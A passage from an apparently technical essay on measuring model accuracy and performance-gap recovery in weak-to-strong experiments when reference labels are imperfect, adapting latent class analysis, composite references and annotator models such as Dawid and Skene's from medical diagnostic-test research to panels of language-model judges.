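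Weighting assumes that every item had a known, nonzero chance of review. If the undisputed items had no chance of review, weighting can't correct for their absence. Weighting also requires an accurate judge, because each mistake on an undisputed item counts several times. In the 1,000-item example, a judge who is wrong about a random 2% of the undisputed items lowers the estimate by about 1.6 points. For an unbiased estimate, the FDA requires both a sample of undisputed cases and a resolver good enough to serve as a reference standard. Expert panels may not be good enough. Philippov and colleagues' three lexicographers chose the same fine-grained sense on only 35.5% of the items they reviewed.

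A judge who knows that every item is disputed may expect the old labels to be wrong, and mixing in undisputed items removes that clue. Judges also should not know which answer came from the reference and which from a model. Philippov and colleagues hid the sources, but their software highlighted the senses that an earlier annotation or the flagging systems had considered plausible. They acknowledge that this may have influenced the reviewers. Blinding works only if the answers do not reveal their source, and it cannot correct errors on items that nobody reviews.

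A third option is a composite reference, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. For example, researchers might count a patient as infected if two tests are both positive, or if either one is. The FDA accepts a composite reference if researchers define it independently of the new test's results, ideally before they collect any specimens. This prevents the new test's results from influencing the reference used to evaluate them.

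A composite can still be inaccurate. Subtil and colleagues give formulas for a case in which 10% of patients are infected and the new test correctly classifies 90% of infected patients and 90% of uninfected patients. Two reference tests each detect 60% of infections and correctly clear 95% of uninfected patients, and all errors are independent. The formulas give the following results.

| Reference for the new test | Measured sensitivity (true value 90%) |
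|---|---|
| One imperfect test | 55.7% |
| Composite, positive if either test is | 49.1% |
| Composite, positive if both tests are | 85.3% |
| Discrepant analysis, second test as resolver | 93.8% |

Discrepant analysis gives the estimates closest to the true values, which supports its defenders, but it is the only method here that overstates sensitivity. Subtil and colleagues consider overestimates more serious than underestimates in medicine. A composite reference never overstates sensitivity or specificity when errors are independent, but it can when errors are shared.

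Some composites also include the test under evaluation. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (2019) lists a study that compared four DNA-based tests and counted a patient as infected if at least two of the four were positive. A benchmark has the same flaw if the model under test is one of the models that voted on its labels. Using a vote among people avoids this flaw if the voters and the voting rule are chosen before anyone runs the models, but it still assumes that the people and the models make unrelated mistakes.

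Judges sometimes cannot settle an item, and removing it can also bias the score. The FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it is, and suggests calculating results twice when some readings are unclear, once counting them as positive and once as negative. Benchmark makers could do something similar by counting unsettled items first as all wrong and then as all right. For the 56 items that Philippov and colleagues removed, this would put GPT-5.5's accuracy between about 94.5% and 95.6%, a wider range than the gap between the top three models.

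## Estimating accuracy without true labels by latent class analysis

Rechecking labels requires a judge who is more reliable than the reference, but latent class analysis does not. It treats the true label as unobserved and infers each labeller's accuracy from how often the labellers agree with one another. This inference requires an assumption about the labellers' errors, usually that they are conditionally independent given the true label. Weak-to-strong training is almost certain to violate that independence assumption.

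### Judging a test when no test is perfect

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test for a disease that no existing test detects perfectly. In a 1988 review, Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. They also warn against the temptation to treat one observer, such as a senior clinician, as free of error, because this biases the estimated error rates of the other observers. Scoring models against imperfect reference labels biases their estimated error rates in the same way.

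On a yes/no benchmark, a labeller's sensitivity is its accuracy on true "yes" items, and its specificity is its accuracy on true "no" items. Prevalence, which in medicine is the share of people who have the disease, is here the share of items whose true label is "yes".

A latent class model links these unknown quantities to the answers that researchers can see. Suppose two labellers' errors are conditionally independent, meaning unrelated once the true label is fixed. The share of items that both call "yes" is then

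$$P(\text{yes, yes}) = p\,\text{Se}_1\text{Se}_2 + (1-p)(1-\text{Sp}_1)(1-\text{Sp}_2)$$

where *p* is the prevalence, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The part multiplied by *p* counts true "yes" items that both labellers get right, and the rest counts true "no" items that both get wrong. Every other pattern of answers has a similar equation. Researchers observe the left-hand sides and look for the values on the right that fit them best.

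### How many labellers are enough

Two labellers can produce four patterns of answers. Their shares must add up to 1, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), so infinitely many combinations of them fit the same data.

Hui and Walter (1980) got around this in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* by applying the same two tests to two populations with different prevalences and assuming that each test had the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are six of each. With *R* labellers and *S* populations, there are (2<sup>*R*</sup> − 1)*S* frequencies for 2*R* + *S* unknowns.

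| Labellers | Populations | Frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

However many labellers there are, two solutions fit their answers equally well. The second reverses every true label in the first, which swaps each labeller's correct answers and errors. Hui and Walter choose between the two by requiring the standard test to be better than guessing.

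Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. Using only the patterns of agreement between the tests, they estimated prevalences of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% at the sanatorium, a sensitivity of about 97% for both tests, and specificities of 99.3% for Mantoux and 98.4% for Tine. The sanatorium researchers had also tested 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture. Mantoux missed 3.0% of them and Tine 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%.

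This was an easy case, because hardly anyone in one population had the disease and most people in the other did. Hui and Walter got nearly the same figures for the Tine test by treating Mantoux as perfect, taking specificity from the school district and sensitivity from the sanatorium. The choice of tests is also slightly odd, because they had written that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, which hardly describes two skin tests.

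The two-population method suits weak-to-strong experiments badly. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its three assumptions: the populations have different prevalences, the tests behave the same way in each population, and the tests are conditionally independent. Burns and colleagues' language test sets would not work as the two populations, because they are all balanced and the method cannot find a unique answer when the prevalences are equal. A model's accuracy also usually differs between subjects, which violates the second assumption. That leaves the option of using three or more labellers on one test set.

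### Three labellers and three agreement rates

The algebra is simplest if each labeller is equally accurate on true "yes" and true "no" items. Let *b* = 2*a* − 1, so that *b* is 0 for a labeller who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. For labellers 1 and 2, let *q*<sub>12</sub> be twice their agreement rate minus 1. (With two subscripts, *q* has nothing to do with the earlier *q* for matching wrong answers.)

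If two labellers' errors are independent, they agree on a share *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>) of the items, and doubling that and subtracting 1 gives

$$q_{12} = b_1 b_2$$

The other two pairs give *q*<sub>13</sub> = *b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub> and *q*<sub>23</sub> = *b*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub>. Combining all three isolates one labeller:

$$b_1^2 = \frac{q_{12}\,q_{13}}{q_{23}}$$

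Suppose the reference is right on 90% of items, the ceiling model on 80% and an outside annotator on 70%. If their errors are independent, the reference agrees with the ceiling model on 74% of items and with the annotator on 66%, and the ceiling model agrees with the annotator on 62%. A researcher who knows only these three rates calculates *q* values of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then *b*<sub>1</sub>² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so *b*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8 and the reference's accuracy is 0.90. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives *b* values of 0.6 for the ceiling model and 0.4 for the annotator, so their accuracies are 0.80 and 0.70.

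The ceiling model's ordinary score, its rate of agreement with the reference, would have been 0.74. The calculation corrects a 6-point error in that score without using any true labels.

The estimates are much less precise than a score based on true labels. In this example, with a test of 1,000 items, the 95% margin of error for the reference's accuracy is about ±5 percentage points. A perfect judge could reach the same precision by checking about 145 randomly chosen items, without assuming anything about how the labellers' errors are related.

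### What shared errors do to the estimates

If the reference and the ceiling model make some of the same mistakes, so that both are wrong on 5% of items instead of the 2% expected under independence, their agreement rate rises from 0.74 to 0.80. Their true accuracies and their agreement with the annotator stay the same.

| | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, shared errors |
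|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.947 |
| Ceiling model | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.835 |
| Outside annotator | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.679 |

The latent class model attributes all agreement between labellers to accuracy. It therefore overestimates the accuracy of the two labellers that share mistakes and underestimates that of the labeller that disagrees with them. In this example the correction replaces a correct estimate with a wrong one, because the ceiling model's uncorrected score, its 80% agreement with the reference, happens to equal its true accuracy.

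The researcher could not tell from the data whether the errors are independent, because three unknowns can fit three agreement rates perfectly either way. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, showed that this is also true of the general three-test model, which has seven frequencies and seven unknowns. They derived explicit formulas for its estimates. A useless test would have a sensitivity equal to the share of all patients who test positive. The estimated sensitivity of a test is this share plus an amount that increases with the test's association with the other two. Shared errors that add to this association therefore make a test look better. Pepe and Janes point out that simulations by Torrance‐Rynard and Walter, in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* (1997), had found the same bias.

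### Six suspect pairs

A weak-to-strong experiment has four labellers (the reference, the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model), and there is reason to expect shared errors in each of the six pairs they form.

The most obvious pair is the supervisor and the student, which learns from the supervisor's labels. A student that beats its supervisor has avoided some of the supervisor's mistakes, but probably not all. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) finds mathematically that the student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of its examples, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other, depending on how much of the supervisors' error the student can represent. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly finds that in linear regression,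 the supervisor's error passes one-to-one to the student in the part of the problem that the student learns. Both papers study idealised problems with numerical errors rather than wrong labels, but their results suggest that the overlap between the supervisor's and student's errors can be large and that the supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine it.

The student and the ceiling model start from the same pretrained model, so they share its misconceptions before any training on labels. The supervisor and the ceiling model can learn the reference labels' systematic mistakes, and the student can learn them from the supervisor, so all three may share errors with test labels from the same source. Hossain and colleagues note that language models used as judges also share training data and model families, so classical assumptions about dependence may not hold.

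In the running example, the supervisor, the student and the reference have true accuracies of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. Suppose the student shares 10 of its 15 errors per 100 items with the supervisor, and the reference's errors are independent of both. The agreement rates are then 0.66 for the reference and the supervisor, 0.78 for the reference and the student, and 0.75 for the supervisor and the student. From these rates, the formula gives estimated accuracies of 0.77 for the supervisor, 0.97 for the student and 0.80 for the reference.

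The student would appear far more accurate than the labels used to score it, and more accurate than the ceiling model, whose true accuracy is 0.90. The student's ordinary score of 0.78 is 7 points too low, while the corrected figure is 12 points too high. If the student shared 12 of its 15 errors with the supervisor, its estimated accuracy would be slightly above 100%, an impossible value that would at least reveal the problem.

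### What the latent class represents

The model sorts items into two hidden classes, which researchers interpret as the true labels. This interpretation needs its own justification, because the classes are whatever division of the items best accounts for the labellers' agreement, and labellers can agree for reasons other than being correct.

Two datasets with known true labels, one medical and one from a survey, show how far latent class estimates of accuracy can be from the true values. Pepe and Janes examined three hearing tests given to 666 people. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau surveyed 954 University of Maryland graduates, asking in three different ways whether they had ever received a bad grade, and the registrar's records gave the true answers. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses both datasets. The table shows the share of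 true cases that each test or question missed.

| | Missed, by true label | Missed, by latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| Survey question 1 | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Survey question 2 | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| Survey question 3 | 25.0% | 1.2% |

Graduates who hid or had forgotten a bad grade probably left it out of every answer. The hidden class is then close to "people who report a bad grade", and measured against that class, questions 1 and 3 are almost perfectly accurate. In the hearing data, the model also estimated the prevalence of impairment at 54%, when the true figure was 42%. Pepe and Janes had the true diagnoses, so they could test conditional independence, and they found that it clearly did not hold.

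The latent class estimates rank the tests and the questions correctly, but they distort the differences between them, and PGR depends on those differences. If hearing test 2 were the weak supervisor, test 1 the student and test 3 the ceiling model, PGR computed from sensitivity would be 0.31 with the true labels and 0.58 with the latent class estimates.

Spencer, building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, explains why the errors usually run in this direction. Suppose that the labellers do better than guessing and that their answers depend only on the hidden class, so the true label adds no further information. The items that are truly "no" are then a mixture of the two hidden classes. A labeller rarely says "yes" to items in the hidden "no" class but often does to items in the hidden "yes" class, and its real rate of false "yes" answers is an average of these two rates. The model's estimate is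 too low because it includes only the rate for the hidden "no" class.

Sometimes it is unclear what the true label would be. Spencer describes an application of Hui and Walter's method to 411 criminal trials in which researchers knew both the jury's verdict and the one the judge would have given. The two populations were burglary and car theft cases. The estimated rate at which judges convicted defendants who should have gone free was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. More data would not settle whether the hidden class means that the defendant committed the crime or that the evidence proved it, and a defendant can commit a crime that the evidence doesn't prove. Because judge and jury hear the same evidence, their agreement may reflect the strength of that evidence more than whether the defendant committed the crime.

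The same doubt applies to chatbot preference labels. If several annotators and models all favour longer answers, the hidden class may be closer to "longer" than to "better". If most of the labellers are related language models, the hidden class may be the answer that such models tend to give. In the published version of *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), Pepe and Janes concluded that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence, partly from a clear clinical definition of the disease and partly from biological knowledge of how the tests work. An AI benchmark likewise needs a written definition of a correct label to help justify such assumptions.

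### Models that allow for dependence

As Spencer notes, Vacek (1985) added terms to the model for dependence between pairs of tests. Within a true class, the probability of each pair of answers from two tests is then the product of their separate probabilities plus or minus a covariance. Subtil and colleagues point out that the covariance can also be negative, for instance when the two tests detect different subgroups of patients.

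Each extra term adds an unknown, and three labellers supply no spare frequencies with which to estimate it. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) gives four tests as the minimum for estimating dependence by classical methods, and even four may not be enough. The four labellers in a weak-to-strong experiment supply 15 frequencies for 9 unknowns. Allowing a covariance for each of the six pairs, in each true class, adds 12 more unknowns, for a total of 21. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes this situation as negative degrees of freedom, in which the data contain too little information for a unique estimate.

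Researchers can reduce the number of unknowns by allowing dependence only where they expect it, but the estimates then depend on where they allow it. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased if the model has the wrong form of dependence. With few tests, measures of model fit may not reveal which form is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that later simulations confirmed this and found that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

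The running example shows how serious this can be for PGR. If we add the ceiling model, with independent errors and a true accuracy of 0.90, to the three labellers above, it agrees with the reference on 82% of items, the supervisor on 66% and the student on 78%. On a balanced yes/no test where each labeller is equally accurate on both classes, two very different explanations fit the data.

| | Supervisor and student share errors | Reference and ceiling model share errors |
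|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Weak supervisor accuracy | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Student accuracy | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Ceiling model accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| True PGR | 0.75 | about 6 |

Both explanations give exactly the same expected frequency for all 16 patterns of answers, so no measure of fit can distinguish them, however large the test set. In one, the student has copied its supervisor's mistakes and is worse than the ceiling model. In the other, the ceiling model has copied the reference's mistakes and the student is far better. These are the two explanations a researcher most needs to tell apart when a student seems to beat its ceiling, and the way the models were trained makes both plausible.

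### Replies from the method's defenders

One remedy is to add a random effect, an unobserved property of each case, such as severity or difficulty, that changes the accuracy of several tests at once. This adds fewer unknown parameters than a separate covariance for every pair of tests. But Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that a single random effect cannot describe two separate pairs of dependent tests. A weak-to-strong experiment could easily have that structure, with the supervisor and student sharing some errors and the reference and ceiling model sharing others.

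Okkaoglu and colleagues tested another form, the log-linear model, with an interaction term for each pair of dependent tests. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) applies a closely related form to language models that act as judges. In the medical simulations, log-linear models that included the correct pairs did substantially better than models that assumed independence, though their performance varied. When Okkaoglu and colleagues instead included every pair and used prior assumptions to shrink unneeded terms towards zero, the results were reasonable if tests shared errors only on diseased patients. With more complex dependence, the calculations often failed to converge. AI labellers can share errors on both "yes" and "no" items, which is the harder case.

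*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives the usual advice, which is to decide which tests are dependent before looking at the data, based on how they work. Weak-to-strong researchers know more about their labellers than most doctors know about their tests, since they trained three of the four, but what they know gives them reason to suspect dependence between every pair.

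*Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* proposes a Bayesian alternative for studies with too few tests. Researchers state in advance which values of the unknowns they consider plausible, and these prior beliefs supply information that the data lack. This works well if earlier studies have measured a test's accuracy. In the table above, though, the choice between the two explanations would depend entirely on the prior. A researcher who thought the reference was probably 90% accurate would get a PGR near 0.75, and one who thought it was probably 80% accurate would get a PGR near 6.

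Some researchers think critics exaggerate the harm of assuming that tests err independently. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring dependence caused by an unmeasured patient characteristic generally introduces little bias, even when the characteristic has a moderate effect on the tests. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of laboratory methods for identifying a gene variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concluded from simulations that assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect, even when the tests are dependent.

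These points are fair for medical tests, many of which rely on different biological mechanisms. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, which covers tests for a pig disease, reports that the World Organisation for Animal Health (OIE) also recommends latent class models in its procedures for validating tests. The paper warns that the estimates depend to some extent on the model chosen. None of this evidence concerns labellers that have learned from one another's answers. In the example where the student copies its supervisor, assuming independence gives a larger error than treating the reference as perfect.

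### Language models as the labellers

Recent studies have applied latent class models to language models and tested the results against true or carefully checked labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgements from seven open-weight models. Each model judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, assessing each answer ten times under each of three prompts. They treated the ten judgements like ten tests on one patient, then compared the latent class estimates with labels from human annotators.

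The repeated judgements were far from independent. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten judgements carried as much information as one or two independent ones. In all 42 settings, a latent class model that assumed independence underestimated the judge's total error rate (the sum of its error rates on correct and incorrect answers), and its 95% interval for the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers excluded the value based on human labels. Such a model counts each repeated verdict as independent evidence, so a judge that gives the same verdict ten times looks highly reliable even when the verdict is wrong.

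Zhang and Martinez then added one parameter for the correlation between judgements. On the balanced part, the new intervals contained the human-label value 90% of the time, but they averaged about 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 before. They reflect the uncertainty more accurately but are much less useful. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75, the improved model still underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by at least 0.10. With the benchmark's standard prompt, four of the seven real models had correlations above 0.75.

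Using different models as judges, instead of asking the same one repeatedly, helps but does not make their votes independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the majority vote of nine model judges with simulated votes that were independent given the true label and the item's difficulty. The simulation already accounts for judges erring together on hard items, so any remaining shortfall suggests that they also share errors for other reasons. As the title indicates, the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

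Latent class methods have done better at the easier task of deciding which models to trust. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combined the answers of nine small language models to 1,560 questions. It used a form of Dawid and Skene's 1979 model of individual annotators to estimate each model's reliability from the models' agreement alone, and gave more reliable models more weight. The weighted answers were right 76.9% of the time, against 71.4% with equal weights. Weights based on true labels gave 76.2%, and the difference between this and 76.9% is small enough to be chance.

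The same model's average confidence in its chosen answers was 99.1%, about 22 points above their actual accuracy. Rozza and colleagues found that the language models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent, but allowing for this made the method slightly less accurate. Weighting the language models well requires only a rough idea of which are more reliable.

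### Adding a few true labels

The schistosomiasis paper suggests addressing the problem with a partial gold standard, meaning true labels for some cases. Zhang and Martinez tried this by revealing the human label for 10% of items. In the settings where judges accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points. That share is the accuracy of whatever produced the answers, which is what a weak-to-strong researcher wants to measure. The result somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled items to contain nearly the same share of correct answers as the full set. The labels did not help the model identify which of the other answers were correct.

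A few labels can be more useful than a sophisticated analysis of agreement. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) tested methods for finding the right answer when 13 AI agents disagree. On simulated agents with independent errors, Dawid and Skene's model scored 99.2% on 160 questions, compared with 97.8% for a majority vote. On real questions from MMLU, the paper's own label-free methods did worse than picking the agent that scored best on five labelled questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, picking the best agent this way took 20 labelled questions to beat the label-free methods.

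Without true labels or an assumption of independence, researchers can calculate only a range of possible accuracies. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) does this for medical tests, and *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does it for panels of language models. A small random sample of trusted labels is more informative. In the four-labeller example, a perfect judge who checked the student's answers on 100 random items would expect to find about 85 correct if the student had copied its supervisor's mistakes, and about 97 if the ceiling model had copied the reference's mistakes.

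## Models of individual annotators and their disagreements

Latent class analysis estimates each annotator's accuracy and the probability of each possible answer for every item. Researchers can score models against those probabilities instead of a single answer key. This makes sense if each item has one true label and annotators miss it only by mistake. In preference data, some annotators may disagree because their tastes differ, and the analysis then counts those differences as errors.

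### One confusion matrix per annotator

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on a medical problem. Several doctors take the same patient's history and disagree, and nobody has the true answers. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to give each answer for each possible true label. For a yes/no task it might look like this:

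| True label | Annotator says yes | Annotator says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This annotator has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. When there are more than two possible answers, the matrix also shows which wrong answers the annotator tends to give.

Dawid and Skene knew neither the matrices nor the true labels, so they used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It alternates between estimating the true labels from the matrices and updating the matrices from counts based on those estimates.

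1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. In the maximisation step, treat the current guess as the truth. Estimate how common each label is, and fill in each annotator's matrix by counting. An item with a 0.8 probability of "yes" counts as 0.8 of a "yes" item and 0.2 of a "no" item.
3. In the expectation step, use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label on each item.
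4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The expectation step can overrule a majority. Suppose an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 says yes and two annotators with an accuracy of 0.7 say no. If both labels are equally common and the annotators' errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.081}{0.130} \approx 0.62$$

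A third "no" from an equally weak annotator would lower the probability of "yes" to 0.41. A low base rate would also lower it. If only 20% of items are truly "yes", the original three votes give a probability of 0.29.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that an annotator who says "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the true label, has no effect on the result. An annotator who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided most of the others are reliable enough to reveal the pattern.

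The three independent labellers from the discussion of latent class analysis, with accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, illustrate how the algorithm converges. With plenty of data, they match their own majority vote on 89%, 85% and 77% of items, and these rates are the first estimates of their accuracies. The estimates are too high for the two weaker labellers because each labeller's own vote counts towards the majority. The next round gives 88%, 82% and 72%, and later rounds gradually approach the true values. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure".

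It is less reliable with little data. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that it often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. An annotator who makes no mistakes on a few items then appears infallible, and their vote decides the label of every other item they rate. Their software avoids this by using a prior equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. Another remedy is to pull each annotator's estimates towards the group average. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested six models on four datasets. Models that described annotators individually generally did best, but those that estimated each annotator in isolation could overfit.

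### Hard items and weak annotators

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every item with the same true label. If annotators label different items, the model can underestimate the skill of those who receive harder ones. Suppose two annotators are both right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones. If 80% of the first annotator's items are easy and 80% of the second's are hard, their overall accuracies are 0.89 and 0.71. The model would give the first annotator's vote more than twice the weight of the second's, although the two are equally skilled. It would also underestimate an expert who reviews only disputed labels, because disputed items tend to be harder.

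Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, separated the two causes. In their model, GLAD, the chance that labeller *i* is right about item *j* is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_i \beta_j)$$

where *α* is the labeller's skill, *β* is how easy the item is, and *σ* is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. A labeller with *α* = 2.2 is right 90% of the time when *β* is 1 and 63% of the time when *β* is 0.25. The EM algorithm works as before, except that the maximisation step estimates skill and easiness together.

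Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Every labeller was perfect on easy images, but on hard ones good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Their model, GLAD, got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, which must be a slip, because a majority vote with 48 good labellers would almost never be wrong. The reported errors fit two good labellers and 48 bad ones, which strongly favours methods that identify the good labellers.

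The gain was smaller on real data. Online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote.

Ignoring difficulty also makes the label probabilities too confident, even when everyone labels the same items. Suppose three annotators with the accuracies above all label a test that is half easy and half hard. Dawid and Skene's model would give the majority in a two-to-one vote about an 84% chance of being right. The real chance is 70%, because split votes come mostly from hard items.

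Estimating an item's difficulty takes many labels, and Whitehill and colleagues had about 22 per photograph. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds two more properties of each item, including how easy its label is to guess, and estimating these takes even more labels. The handful of models in a weak-to-strong experiment could not supply enough labels per item.

### Panels of language-model judges

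Language models are cheap annotators, so researchers have adapted these methods to panels of model judges. A full confusion matrix works poorly for such panels when judges give ratings and the test set is small. On a five-point scale, each judge's matrix has 25 entries, and with only 50 items, most entries have almost no data. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the matrix with five parameters per judge. One measures how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality, and the other four are the judge's thresholds between adjacent ratings.

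Ahn tested this on 30 random panels of five judges and measured how closely the combined scores' ranking of items matched the ranking from human ratings. The table shows the average rank correlation with 50 items.

| | Simple average | Dawid and Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.518 |
| Dialogue responses | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.718 |
| Translations | 0.442 | 0.423 | 0.442 |

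Dawid and Skene's model did worse than a simple average on all three tasks, and AGORA did barely better. Weighting helped more when judges varied widely in how much they agreed with the rest of the panel. Researchers can check for this variation before collecting any human labels.

No weighting method can remove mistakes that the judges share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a hypothetical panel of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority on 90.9% of items, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time.

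Other models target particular faults. For example, a judge may favour whichever answer appears first. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and estimate the bias from the difference. If a judge prefers answer A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, averaging the log-odds removes this bias and gives a preference of 71%.

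Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate which of a panel's verdicts are unreliable. They predict each judge's answer from the other judges' answers alone, so that no judge's vote can support itself. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbot answers, a vote among 17 judges contradicted the human choice on 34% of items. The disagreement rate was 19.5% in the half of items that their method rated safest and 22% in the half chosen using Dawid and Skene's model.

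### Scoring the three models against probabilities

Scoring a model against label probabilities means giving it credit on each item equal to the probability of the answer it chose, then averaging the credits. In the earlier three-vote example, a model that answers "yes" gets a credit of 0.62 and one that answers "no" gets 0.38.

The table applies this to the running example, using an outside pool of three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. It assumes the annotators' errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors.

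| | True accuracy | Score against the most probable label | Score against the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Student | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Ceiling model | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PGR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both methods shrink the gaps between models without changing PGR. Using probabilities shrinks the gaps more but also reduces the noise, because uncertain items count for less. Overall, comparing two models takes about 7% fewer items with probabilities. Researchers can undo the shrinkage by replacing *e* in the formula for independent errors with the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) over all items, where *p* is an item's probability of "yes", and solving for *a*, the true accuracy.

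That correction is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. Because Rozza and colleagues' panel of small language models was overconfident, its probabilities would have been little different from an ordinary answer key with many errors.

Researchers must keep the models under evaluation out of the annotator pool. If they add the student to the three annotators and correctly weight its vote for its accuracy of 0.85, every label probability shifts towards the student's answer. The student's score rises from 0.74 to 0.85, while the ceiling model's rises only to 0.82 and the weak supervisor's to 0.66. PGR rises from 0.75 to 1.21, a false super-recovery, even though every accuracy in the calculation is correct.

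Adding all three models to the pool would restore the right scores only if their errors were independent, which is very unlikely given how they are trained. Leaving each model out of its own pool, as Ba and colleagues do with judges, removes the self-support but scores the three models against three different references. A single pool that excludes all three avoids both problems, as long as it contains no models closely related to the student.

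### When annotators want different things

Suppose ten people compare pairs of chatbot answers. Seven prefer concise answers and three prefer detailed ones, and on half of the pairs the two preferences conflict. Dawid and Skene's model would estimate that the seven are right 100% of the time and the three 50% of the time. On a pair that splits the group 7 to 3, it would assign the majority's choice a probability of almost 1. Label probabilities measure certainty about a single answer, and they can completely hide a stable division of opinion.

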